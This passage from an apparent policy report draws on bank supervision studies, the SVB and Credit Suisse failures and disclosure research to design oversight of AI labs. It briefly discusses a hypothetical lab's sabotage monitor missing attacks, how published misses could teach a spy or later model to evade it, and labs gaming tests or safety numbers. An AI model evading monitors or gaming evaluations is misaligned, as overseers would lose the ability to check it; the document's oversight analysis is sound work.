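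Examiners can also differ in how strict they are. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule set by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the two kinds of examiner at the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners upgraded banks more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades.

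To check whether the tougher grades were accurate, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks whose state examiners were more lenient than the federal ones were more likely to end up in severe distress, which suggests that the federal examiners were seeing real problems. The rotation can't show how a bank would behave if its examiner were always strict, because a bank that gets a tough grade knows that an easier examiner may come next.

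In an early draft, Agarwal and colleagues thought that capture by the industry might partly explain the state examiners' leniency. In the later version, they found no support for the claim that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. They pointed instead to the states' concern for their local economies and to differences in staff and money. An AI supervisor could have the same weakness without any corruption if officials worried that a tough decision would hurt a leading national industry.

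A later change in who supervised the thrifts provided another test. In 1989 Congress abolished the board that had overseen the move to Dallas and created the Office of Thrift Supervision to replace it. The new agency also earned a reputation for leniency, and Congress abolished it after the 2008 crisis. Its thrifts moved to the OCC and the FDIC, which were stricter supervisors.

Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that these thrifts then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent on average. The increase came mainly from thrifts with plenty of capital, and especially from those that changed how they were managed after the switch. Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors pushed thrifts to fix weaknesses in management and lending that had been holding them back. More lending isn't the same as less risk, so this is better evidence about how strict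 supervision affects lending than about whether it makes banks safer.

### What inspectors make banks admit

Some European and Brazilian studies suggest that when supervisors intervene, one of the first things to change is how honest a bank is about its loans.

A bank can avoid recording a loss on a loan to a failing company by lending the company a little more to keep up its payments. The Bank of Italy chooses some banks for surprise inspections almost at random, so comparing inspected banks with others largely avoids the bias that arises when supervisors inspect the worst banks. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, found that inspected banks reclassified more of their loans as bad. These loans had presumably been bad before the inspectors arrived, and the banks had been hiding some of their losses.

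In Portugal, inspectors examined the loans of several banks in detail. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, found that an inspected bank became 20 percent less likely to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because their lenders keep supporting them. Refinancing these firms had let the bank hide its losses, and it had no reason to continue once it had to recognize those losses.

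According to an earlier version of the Portuguese study, however, banks changed their lending only in the industries that inspectors had looked at. If inspectors studied construction loans, for example, a bank became more careful about construction but didn't change its other lending. Supervisors who want broad improvement may have to inspect many industries, or keep banks from predicting which ones they will inspect next.

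Software can produce some of the same effects. Brazil's central bank uses it to search banks' data for inconsistencies, and supervisors follow up on what it finds. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found that banks then corrected their credit risk reports and lent less to weak borrowers (*The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, 2025 working paper).

But a European Central Bank study (Demartis, 2026) suggests that lighter checks have only a short-lived effect. It compared two ways of supervising commercial property loans at large euro-area banks between 2020 and 2024. After inspectors visited in person, banks set aside more money against bad loans, and the increase lasted. Targeted remote reviews, which are less intrusive but can cover many more banks, produced an immediate improvement that soon faded. Supervisors choose which banks to inspect in person, so the visits may not explain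 the whole difference.

### What closer supervision costs

Banks complain that supervision slows them down and reduces lending, and some research supports the complaint. Hirtle and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that most studies link tougher supervisory standards to slower loan growth, more careful lending or both.

Europe announced that a central supervisor would take over banks above a certain size. *The Burden of Bank Supervision* (Cerulli, Fiordelisi and Marques-Ibanez, 2021) compared banks that expected heavier supervision as a result with a control group that didn't, and found that the first group cut lending significantly relative to the second. These banks were responding to what they thought supervision would be like, so some of the downside came before the new supervisor could have produced any benefit.

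The other studies' results are more mixed. Inspected Italian banks lent less, but only temporarily, and Passalacqua and colleagues found that the inspections benefited the wider economy. The Portuguese inspections immediately pushed some zombie firms into default. Those defaults may help the economy in the long run, but they are hard on the firms' workers.

Hirtle and colleagues found no clear reduction in growth or profits at banks that received extra attention. In one version of their analysis, the top banks grew about half a percentage point more slowly, but the difference was too uncertain to be evidence of an effect. Eisenbach and colleagues found that more supervisory hours made unusually high operating expenses more likely, which fits what banks say about compliance costs. They still estimate, roughly, that the benefits of hiring more supervisors exceed the costs.

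These results contradict one another less than they seem to. A bank preparing for a new supervisor may turn away good borrowers as well as bad ones, while one that already has a competent supervisor may lose mainly the loans it shouldn't have made. How much good lending is lost therefore depends on how well supervisors explain what they want, and the loss probably shrinks as banks get used to them.

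### What carries over to AI labs

These studies compare more supervision with less, strict examiners with lenient ones, and nearby offices with distant ones. Supervisors kept most of their findings confidential in every case, so the research can't show whether they would have done better or worse by publishing them. In a survey of the field, Hirtle and Kovner also conclude that the effect of disclosure is difficult to separate from changes in supervision and regulation. None of the studies compares a government examiner with an independent auditor who publishes. They support giving someone the power to look closely and demand changes, which is a large part of the case for supervision, but they aren't evidence for keeping findings confidential.

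Banking also has a long record of failures to learn from. Economists can count bad loans every quarter, and a 20-year study will include several downturns. Even in 1983, supervisors knew which investments were dangerous. A rule that lapsed in 1980 had required thrifts to hold 3 percent capital against ordinary home loans, 7 percent against commercial property and 8 percent against construction.

Nobody could write a similar list for AI labs with the same confidence. The accidents people fear most haven't happened, so there are no data on which practices lead to them. An examiner could track substitutes, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that Larkfield's monitor catches. But the thrifts' reported capital rose while their real capital was falling, and a lab under pressure to improve one number could easily do so while its models became less safe.

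There are also too few labs for this kind of research. Suppose five labs each have a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in any year, and good supervision would cut it to 5 percent. Over four years, the chance of no incidents would be about 12 percent without supervision (0.9²⁰) and 36 percent with it (0.95²⁰), so even a perfect record would be only modest evidence that supervision was working. If there were one or two incidents, both supporters and critics of supervision could claim that the record supported them.

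The finding that supervision costs banks little may not carry over either. A bank that avoids bad loans protects its own shareholders as well as the public, so a supervisor who makes it more careful may also benefit the bank. A lab that delays a powerful model to protect strangers could lose customers to a rival and get nothing in return. If so, labs would have more reason than banks to resist supervision. The public would also have to wait longer for useful AI, a drawback that no bank study has measured.

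The findings about honesty are more likely to apply. Banks in Italy, Portugal and Brazil acknowledged bad news that they already had, or could easily have had, once someone with authority inspected them. That doesn't depend on anything peculiar to lending. Larkfield's 96 percent detection rate, like a thrift's padded capital ratio, was comforting, and nobody inside the firm had much reason to challenge it. Auditors with enough access might produce the same effect, although the inspectors in these studies were backed by a government agency's powers.

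The move to Dallas left the thrifts' rules and the supervisor's legal powers unchanged, but the loss of staff was enough to change how hundreds of firms behaved. A law that gave an AI agency strong powers but only a handful of qualified examiners might therefore achieve very little. Regulators may be especially tempted to leave labs alone at the wrong time, since the labs' technology keeps creating new kinds of risk, as deregulation did for the thrifts.

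Even a well-funded agency would have to decide where to send its people. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half. Supervisory hours at banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose by about 90 percent, after adjusting for size and risk, while hours at smaller banks fell by more than 20 percent. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones. That trade may have been sensible, because the failure of a giant bank can damage a whole economy. A similar trade would be harder to defend for AI if a smaller lab could build a model nearly as dangerous as the leading lab's.

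An AI supervisor could get better evidence in less than 20 years by choosing some of its examinations by lot, as in the Italian inspections. With five labs and eight topics, such as control of internal models or protection against theft, it would have 40 combinations of lab and topic. Each year it could draw 20 for close examination and measure all 40 before and after, using tests that the labs hadn't seen. A difference-in-differences comparison would then show whether the examined areas had improved more than the others.

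The Portuguese banks improved only where inspectors had looked, and if labs behave the same way, this design should detect the effect. If a lab instead tightened its safeguards on every topic after being examined on one, the comparison would understate the effect of supervision. The agency would also need to examine any serious danger immediately, even if it had not been randomly selected, and leave those cases out of the comparison. The results would show whether examinations improve a lab's safeguards, but not whether those safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

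## Why examiners who found problems did not always stop them

Closer supervision makes banks safer on average, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 after supervisors had spent years recording problems at both banks. Officials may fail to stop a known problem because the law gives them too little power, because they are reluctant to use the power they have, or because their procedures are too slow. The reason matters for AI labs, since new powers won't help if officials don't use them.

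Confidentiality normally hides this kind of failure. While SVB was open, its customers couldn't see how many problems examiners had found or how long the examiners had waited to act. Outsiders can study these two banks only because the authorities published much of the record afterward.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. *Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own conduct, reports that the bank's assets rose from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It also reports that customers withdrew over $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and that managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's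 regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

Examiners had given SVB a composite rating of 2 every year from 2017 to 2021, and a 1, the best grade, for liquidity. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers had, according to the American Action Forum, a conservative policy group. Twelve were the more urgent kind, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

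| Date | What examiners knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | SVB was breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk | Made no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Its stress tests and emergency funding plans were inadequate | Issued six findings but put off a downgrade |
| May 2022 | The board, risk managers and internal auditors weren't doing their jobs | Issued three urgent findings |
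| August 2022 | SVB's own stress test showed it could run about $18 billion short within 30 days | Cut the composite rating to 3 but still called its liquidity adequate |
| November 2022 | SVB's model had predicted rising income while income fell | Issued the first finding on interest-rate risk and planned another downgrade |
| March 10, 2023 | The bank was failing | The planned downgrade and a memorandum of understanding were still unfinished |

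Some of the delay was procedural. A new team took over in 2021, when SVB passed $100 billion in assets, and by that autumn the team was considering a downgrade. The Federal Reserve found that officials held off because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only months earlier. They examined the bank again first, and the downgrade came nine months later.

The new rating created a presumption that supervisors would take at least informal enforcement action, so they began drafting a memorandum of understanding. Several offices had to work on it, and they paused to consider whether upcoming examinations might add to it. The draft that the Federal Reserve (2023) later released is dated March 10, 2023, the day the bank closed.

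Supervisors' reluctance to act explains at least as much. Federal rules required a bank of SVB's size to have a qualified chief risk officer, and for most of 2022 SVB had none. Supervisors could have cited the violation but did not, because the bank was looking for someone. They also accepted the bank's description of its 30-day cash shortfall as merely "operational". In October 2022, the bank's managers reduced that shortfall by roughly $13 billion by changing the assumptions in the test that measured it. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it the following year.

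The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* lists steps that supervisors could have recommended in 2022, such as an enforcement action limiting SVB's risk-taking until it had fixed its management. Supervisors had the power to do much more than they did, so a lack of power explains little of why they did not stop the problems at SVB.

Examiners also didn't fully understand what they were seeing. One person typically reviewed interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio in two or three weeks, sometimes along with other subjects. The new team considered a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023. Meanwhile, Fed staff in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision "strong" or "effective" every year.

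Some critics think supervisors focused on the wrong problems. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that good supervision concentrates on the material risks that could make a bank fail. The open findings support his argument, since 13 of the 31 were about computer systems, data or information security, and only one was about interest-rate risk. In its review, the Fed partly agreed, concluding that supervisors had focused too much on requirements and too little on the underlying risks.

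Earlier reviews had found the same problem. After the 2008 crisis, a draft internal Federal Reserve report found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not always required banks to fix them quickly. The Fed never finished the report. In 2011, its inspector general reviewed 35 failed banks and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late. The Fed acknowledged this in 2023.

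### What Credit Suisse's supervisor tried

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, repeatedly examined Credit Suisse and took action against it. By its own count, it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act, 113 of them high-risk or critical (FINMA, 2023). Since 2012 it had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals.

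FINMA did much more than send letters to Credit Suisse. Its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) describes orders to hold more capital, a ban on new ventures that would make the investment bank riskier, and a demand that the bank record the responsibilities of about 600 senior managers. After two expensive scandals in 2021, FINMA told the bank's chair that it doubted the executives could cope in a difficult situation. By late 2022, 11 of the 13 members of the executive board were new.

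Credit Suisse responded to most of FINMA's criticisms, but it repaired only the specific control that FINMA had criticized, and a similar weakness then turned up in another department or country. Scandals and losses continued, customers lost confidence, and in March 2023 they withdrew money so fast that the Swiss government arranged the bank's sale to UBS.

FINMA blames its limited powers. It couldn't impose fines, couldn't routinely publish its enforcement proceedings, and had no "senior managers regime", which would let it hold named executives responsible for failures in their areas. It could intervene in the bank's strategy only if it showed that the strategy created risks the bank hadn't adequately covered, for instance with capital. An appeal could also suspend some of its orders. These gaps are real, but FINMA has an obvious reason to blame the law after the collapse of a bank it supervised.

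A parliamentary inquiry was less forgiving, criticizing FINMA for relaxing capital requirements and regretting that its supervision hadn't been more effective (Swiss Parliament, 2024). It still blamed the bank's management for the crisis and found no official misconduct that had caused it. The inquiry's main complaint about FINMA was the "regulatory filter", a 2017 concession that let Credit Suisse's parent company value its subsidiaries more favorably when it calculated its capital. Without the filter, the bank would have fallen below the minimum capital requirement in 2022, according to *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio*, an article on the inquiry.

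That concession probably mattered more than FINMA's lack of fines. If a Swiss bank falls below its capital requirement and doesn't fix the shortfall by FINMA's deadline, FINMA can begin a forced restructuring. The filter kept reported capital above the requirement, so the clearest legal condition for drastic action was never met. Swissinfo reports that the lawmakers called the filter lawful but inappropriate. FINMA (2024) said it understood the criticism, and in its annual report for that year it accepted in particular that the filter had no limit in time or amount.

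Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA never used what they describe as a bank supervisor's strongest power, withdrawing the license, against Credit Suisse. Closing one of the world's largest banks could have caused the panic that FINMA existed to prevent, so its restraint doesn't necessarily show reluctance. The case somewhat supports the argument for stronger powers, especially ones that officials could use without wrecking the bank. It also suggests that any supervisor can do only so much with a badly run company.

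### How politics changes the examiner's job

The same examiners, with the same legal powers, may act faster under some leaders than under others. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks, and the Fed raised the asset threshold for its more demanding supervision program from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

Attitudes changed too, without any written order. Staff told the 2023 reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing them. In 2021, staff warned SVB that a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems was coming, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. Between 2016 and 2022, the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

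It is unclear how much this change in policy contributed to SVB's failure. The Fed acknowledged in its review that the effect was hard to judge, and bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's conclusions on the subject both the most interesting and the most nebulous. The American Action Forum puts more of the blame on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases. Supervisors were also slow to act long before 2018, so the change seems to have worsened an existing problem.

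The policy has since moved back toward restraint. By the end of 2025, the number of open findings at banks with less than $100 billion in assets had fallen to about its level before the 2023 failures. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve began reviewing every open finding about banks' safety. It closes a finding, or downgrades it to an observation, if the problem has no significant probability of significantly harming the bank's finances. Examiners can't criticize a bank merely for not following the best practice they have seen elsewhere.

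The Fed argues that banks and examiners should concentrate on the risks that could make a bank fail, and that banks should know exactly what they need to fix. That is a sensible aim after the 13 findings on SVB's computers and data. But Michael Barr, the Fed governor who oversaw the SVB review, warned in November 2025 that weakening supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before it was too late.

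SVB's record partly supports his warning. The bank was still making good profits when examiners criticized its board and risk managers in May 2022, and those profits were one reason the examiners had kept its ratings high for so long. A standard based on financial harm would have made the criticism harder to justify. Under the revised test in force since January 2026, a large bank can still count as "well managed" if one of its three components has the milder of the two deficient grades. SVB had exactly one such grade in August 2022, so it would have passed.

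An AI supervisor would face the same swings, and might find it hardest to restrain a lab when its products were selling well.

### Rules that nobody published

Bankers often make the opposite complaint, that examiners are too ready to act and answer to nobody. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, consider comments and defend the result in court, but an examiner can make much the same demand in a confidential letter. Suppose she sees one bank test its emergency plan every quarter and then criticizes five others for testing theirs once a year. Quarterly testing has become a rule for those five banks, although no legislature or court has considered it.

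A bank that objects can appeal inside the agency, but it can't publish the letter to win support, and it may face the same examiner next year. In a talk recorded in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), the historian Sean Vanatta said "supervision is what supervisors say it is". His co-author, Peter Conti-Brown, said that Congress repeatedly shouts at supervisors after a crisis and then gives them more discretion. Kupiec (2023) asked the Senate Banking Committee to apply freedom-of-information law to the Fed's district banks and to put more resources into congressional oversight.

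This complaint is largely right about accountability. Bankers and their critics both have reason to dislike the secrecy, because it can hide both rules that examiners made up and findings that they dropped to avoid conflict with a bank. Secrecy would be an even bigger problem at AI labs, where standards are so unsettled that most early findings would in effect be new rules.

The usual remedy is to make examiners prove more before they act, but the case of Silicon Valley Bank shows that this can weaken supervision. The Fed reaffirmed in 2018, and wrote into a formal rule in 2021, that supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law. That was fair to the banks, but in the same period the Fed's examiners came to feel that they needed more evidence than before, which delayed some actions and in some cases led them not to act.

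### Would auditors have done better?

SVB and Credit Suisse both had clean audit opinions when they collapsed. KPMG had issued its opinion on SVB two weeks earlier. Credit Suisse had published PwC's opinion five days before the sale to UBS, although PwC also reported that the bank's internal controls over financial reporting were ineffective. Clean opinions of this kind cover only the accounts, so these cases are weak evidence about how well the much broader audits proposed for AI labs would work.

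Switzerland offers a closer comparison. A Swiss bank also hires an audit firm, with FINMA's approval, to check whether it complies with supervisory law. At Credit Suisse, the audit firm produced about 100 findings and recommendations a year, yet until just before the sale it confirmed that the bank met the conditions of its license. From 2015 onward, FINMA appointed 23 other outside investigators, some to look into serious control weaknesses that the audit firm had missed.

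Auditors who can publish on their own authority have one advantage over SVB's examiners because they don't need several government offices to agree on a draft. But they can be just as reluctant to act on incomplete evidence, since a mistaken public warning might ruin the client and end the auditor's business. Even an auditor willing to publish a warning in 2021 couldn't have ordered SVB to take less risk.

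### A power to stop a lab

Rosenbacke and colleagues found that no frontier lab had named anyone outside the lab who could stop it from doing something dangerous. METR and the other embedded evaluators can ask questions and publish, but they can't halt a training run. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, though its powers may not cover internal tests. The American administration cut off public access to Fable without a supervision statute. But as of December 2026, no outside body has a clear, standing power to stop a lab from training a model or using one internally, so in practice the lab's own managers and directors make those decisions.

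Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving the power to a supervisor inside each lab, first by contract and later by law. It would cover a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the lab's chief executive, and the lab couldn't dismiss them. A pooled fund would pay for the team. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Labs would also say publicly whether anyone has ever used the power or tested it under independent observation, because an untested stop might not work. The main worry is that a lab would agree to the arrangement and then define the triggers so that nothing ever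 met them.

A more immediate gap in the list is that a model that writes training code inside the lab, like Larkfield's, might not meet any of the three triggers. The supervisor would also need smaller powers, such as removing one of a model's permissions. Credit Suisse's history suggests that officials will use these more readily than a power to close the company.

How much evidence an examiner needs before issuing an order should depend on what the order would cost. Suppose that taking Larkfield's model off training code for two weeks would cost the lab $10 million, and that a serious failure during that time would do $1 billion of harm. If the restriction would prevent the failure, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of failure is above 1 percent ($10 million ÷ $1 billion). An examiner who waited until failure was more likely than not would be setting the threshold at least 50 times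 too high. Halting a training run at a cost of $500 million would be justified only if the chance of the same harm were above 50 percent. Nobody knows the real figures for AI, but cheap and reversible orders need much less evidence than expensive ones.

A low standard of proof would cause false alarms, so the lab needs protection too. The restriction could lapse after 14 days unless the agency produced evidence to extend it. An appeal shouldn't suspend the restriction, or the lab could keep using the model until the case was over.

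Officials should also have to explain a decision not to act. In April 2022, SVB showed its supervisors a list of basic gaps in how it managed interest-rate risk, and they recorded no concerns. The supervisors had a presumption in favor of enforcement but no deadline, and they were still drafting an enforcement action when the bank failed. At a lab, an examiner who saw a serious alert and let the work continue could be required to write down why by the end of the day.

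## What secrecy and publication each do to safety and trust

If an examiner must record why she let a lab carry on, someone must decide who may read her reasons. Bank supervisors would keep them confidential, as they did with their record on SVB until the bank had closed. They argue that secrecy prevents bank runs and makes bankers more candid. AI labs usually argue instead that publication could reveal trade secrets and help attackers. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others for AI labs.

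### Labs have no depositors

A bank makes long-term loans with money that its customers can withdraw at any time. A customer who expects others to do so has good reason to withdraw first, even if she thinks the bank is sound. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) gives this as one reason disclosure can do more harm at a bank than at other companies.

A lab's customers aren't in this position. If one hospital drops Larkfield's model, the model doesn't become more dangerous for the hospitals that keep it. After a bad report, investors might refuse to put in more money, which would hurt a lab that depends on new funding, but they can't demand back overnight what they have already invested.

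The fear of runs may be exaggerated even for banks. When the FDIC proposed publishing its enforcement orders in 1985, banks warned that this would cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the plan (Kleymenova and Tomy, *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, 2019). Congress required publication anyway in 1989, during the worst American banking crisis since the Great Depression.

*The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis* (Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, 1999) studied 35 banking groups that announced formal orders over the next few years. Their share prices fell by about 5 percent on average over three days. Total deposits fell by less than 2 percent in the quarter of the announcement, but large time deposits, which were often not fully insured, fell by about 10 percent.

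Investors also seem to have distinguished between banks. When Bank of Boston announced its order, shares in the New England banks with the most commercial property loans fell by about 6 percent, while shares in those with the fewest barely moved. Bank supervisors may still have reason to be cautious, because deposits can leave much faster now than in 1990, as SVB's did, but that reason doesn't apply to AI labs.

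### Would a lab admit a flaw?

The candor argument applies to labs much better. Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, modeled it in 2008, and *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains the model. Supervisors can't see everything in a bank, so they depend partly on what the bank tells them. A bank that admits a problem has to deal with the supervisor, which is a burden. If the supervisor publishes what it learns, the bank also faces the market's reaction. Healthy banks have little to fear from publication, so it discourages honesty mainly at weak banks, where supervisors need it most.

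In its simplest form, the argument is that a firm admits a flaw only if admitting it costs less than the firm can expect to lose by hiding it. Suppose a Larkfield engineer had discovered, before the examination, that the monitor missed a quarter of new attacks. Telling the examiners would cost Larkfield $4 million in repairs and extra supervision. If Larkfield says nothing, there is a 30 percent chance that the examiners find the flaw anyway, in which case it pays the same $4 million plus a $20 million fine. If findings are public, Larkfield also loses $15 million of business, whether it reports the flaw or the examiners find it.

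| | Findings stay confidential | Findings become public |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of admitting the flaw | $4 million | $19 million |
| Cost if examiners find it hidden | $24 million | $39 million |
| Expected cost of hiding it (30 percent of the row above) | $7.2 million | $11.7 million |
| Cheaper choice | Admit | Hide |

Publication changes Larkfield's decision from admitting the flaw to hiding it, because it adds $15 million to the cost of admitting the flaw but only 30 percent of that, or $4.5 million, to the expected cost of hiding it.

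Publication makes candor harder to obtain, but a supervisor that publishes could still make honesty the cheaper choice by raising the fine to $45 million or improving its own chance of finding the flaw to 49 percent. If findings were confidential, a 17 percent chance would be enough. Larkfield would have the strongest reason to be honest if the examiners published only the flaws Larkfield had hidden, because admitting a flaw would cost it $4 million and hiding one would cost an expected $11.7 million.

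This argument applies only to flaws the lab knows about. Confidentiality wouldn't have helped OpenAI's leaders report a message board they hadn't heard about. Examiners who can read the logs also depend less on the lab to disclose flaws.

Letting each lab choose whether to publish its grade can have nearly the same effect as requiring publication. Suppose five labs have grades from 1 (the best) to 5, one each, and customers assume that any lab that stays silent is average, a 3. The labs with a 1 and a 2 publish. The silent labs now average 4, so the lab with a 3 publishes too, and then the lab with a 4, which reveals the last lab's grade. Prescott and Slivinski conclude that a supervisor who wants secrecy must also forbid banks to publish, which is why a bank can't advertise an excellent rating. By the same logic, someone who wants grades published could simply let labs publish them, although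 this works only if labs can't fake their grades and customers care about them.

### When secrecy leads to leniency

Prescott's model assumes that both the supervisor's findings and its actions are secret. In the model in Berlin's *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), investors can see when a supervisor makes a bank raise more capital, so a weak bank that admits its weakness to the supervisor suffers for it even if the supervisor publishes nothing. To keep weak banks honest, the supervisor has to excuse some of them from raising capital.

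The share of honest weak banks that a supervisor must let off depends on how good it is at catching lies. Suppose it requires no extra capital from banks it believes are strong, and its checks catch 80 percent of weak banks that pretend to be strong. A liar then has a 20 percent chance of avoiding the requirement. Weak banks will tell the truth only if honesty gives them at least the same chance, so the supervisor must let off at least 20 percent of those that do. If its checks catch only 30 percent of liars, it must let off at least 70 percent. Nearly all banks would then tell it the truth, but it would require no extra capital from most of the weak ones.

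Berlin concludes that disclosure is better when the supervisor's own methods are relatively inaccurate. This result depends on penalties being limited, because a supervisor that could threaten enormous penalties would get honest answers at almost no cost and should keep those answers confidential.

An AI supervisor would start with inaccurate methods, so Berlin's model supports publication. But the model fits some supervisory orders better than others. Customers would notice if a supervisor delayed Larkfield's next public release, whereas nobody outside the lab would notice if it stopped an internal AI model from working on training code. Prescott's argument for secrecy is stronger in the second case, where unfortunately the public has no other source of information.

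### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Goldstein and Sapra give little weight to trade secrets because a leak loses one company money but benefits its competitors, so the loss to society could be small or even zero. That reasoning is incomplete for AI, because a leaked training method could speed up every lab. This risk was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's evidence.

That is a good reason to hide methods but not results. The public could learn that Larkfield's monitor misses a quarter of attacks without learning anything about how Larkfield trains its models.

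The risk of helping attackers is a better reason for secrecy, and bank supervision offers little guidance on it. In the invented examination, Larkfield's monitor missed 52 of the examiners' 200 attacks. A report that described those 52 would show a spy how to evade the monitor, and would show a later model the same thing if it were in that model's training data. Publishing only the detection rate would still help an attacker choose which lab to try first.

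Software companies have a similar problem with security flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, and then publishes. This approach would suit many flaws at AI labs too, but it works badly if nobody knows how to fix the flaw, or if people have already downloaded the model and the lab can't update their copies.

The tests themselves need to stay secret for longer. Goldstein and Sapra advise bank regulators not to reveal the full models behind their stress tests, because banks would prepare for the test instead of developing their own ways to manage risk. An AI lab could similarly prepare by training on the examiners' questions, so examiners would have to keep a stock of unused ones, though they could still publish the score.

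### When bank orders became public

The 1989 law is the closest we have to a direct test of what publication does. It required American regulators to publish every final enforcement order, which they had not done systematically before. Kleymenova and Tomy compared serious orders, such as cease-and-desist orders, from before and after the change.

Freedom-of-information requests to the FDIC and the National Archives for the secret orders failed, so Kleymenova and Tomy identified the orders from termination notices. When a regulator ended an old order after 1989, it had to publish the termination, which named the bank and gave the order's original date. Because this method misses secret orders that ended before the law changed, they went back only about four years before the change, to 1985, and followed banks until 1997. Their main sample has 1,105 banks that received orders and 920 similar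 banks that didn't.

After adjusting for banks' condition, Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators were five times as likely to issue a bank an order in the public period. Regulators also relied more on warning signs that outsiders could see. The table compares a bank at the 75th percentile of each measure with one at the 25th.

| Measure | Relative chance of an order before 1989 | Relative chance afterward |
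|---|---|---|
| Bad loans and similar assets | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Capital | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Profitability | About 1 | 0.76 |

When orders were secret, a bank with plenty of capital was about as likely to get one as a bank with little. Once orders were public, it was only about half as likely.

The law also gave regulators more resources and allowed larger penalties, and it came during a crisis, so publicity may not explain all of this. The best evidence that publicity mattered comes from a 2020 version of the study, which found that regulators became more likely to act, and acted faster, in counties with higher newspaper circulation, according to Chicago Booth. The study also found that orders became harder to read and 46 percent longer, with more boilerplate. Regulators seem to have been writing partly to protect their own reputations.

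Officials who expect public scrutiny have a reason to act sooner, which would have been useful at Silicon Valley Bank. But they also have a reason to concentrate on problems the public can already see. That would be a serious weakness in an AI supervisor, because a lab's most worrying model may be one no outsider has heard of.

Total deposits also fell after an order, by 3 to 7 percent more in the public period than in the secret one. Uninsured deposits fell by about 25 percent compared with those at similar banks without orders. These declines are larger than those Jordan and colleagues found, perhaps because Kleymenova and Tomy followed the banks for three years rather than one quarter. Local newspapers covered only about a tenth of the orders, and deposits fell much further at the banks whose orders they covered. In *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, Kleymenova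 and Tomy found that the money mostly went to neighboring banks and came back in the years after the order ended.

The effect on the banks is harder to judge. Banks with public orders improved their loan quality more than those with secret ones, and in most comparisons their capital also improved more. Yet in the 2020 version, banks with public orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail, and they failed nearly nine months sooner. The next version, *Observing Enforcement* (2021), still found that they failed faster despite better capital and loans.

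Faster failure can be good if a bank would otherwise stay open too long, as the Dallas district's failing thrifts did. But some of the banks with public orders might have recovered if their depositors had stayed, and the study can't show how many.

The study also can't settle how publication affects banks' candor with examiners, because it doesn't measure what banks told them, and examination reports stayed confidential throughout. It is fairly good evidence that publishing a supervisor's decisions makes the supervisor act more often, but it provides little evidence about the effects of publishing everything the supervisor reads.

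### What published stress tests changed

Bank supervisors have disclosed more about stress tests, which estimate how much capital a large bank would have left after a severe recession. The Federal Reserve first published results for individual banks in 2009, when 10 of the 19 banks it tested needed more capital. Prescott and Slivinski, who defend secret examinations, thought publishing these results made sense because the tests were supposed to restore confidence, which secret results could not do.

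Investors did learn something from the results. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) examined nine dates on which the Fed disclosed information about the tests. It measured the size of each bank's share price move, regardless of direction, after allowing for the wider market. Earlier researchers had often used the average change, which can hide a strong reaction because a 3 percent rise on good news about one bank cancels out a 3 percent fall on bad news about another. Share price moves were unusually large on most of the nine dates, especially at riskier banks.

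They also looked for the harm that Goldstein and Sapra had warned about. Stock analysts kept covering the tested banks, and their forecasts didn't get worse. Banks didn't noticeably shift their lending toward categories that the tests treated favorably, or lend less to one another. These findings are reassuring but incomplete, because most of the tests took place in good times, when few banks failed them, and the data would not reveal whether a bank changed which borrowers it chose within a category.

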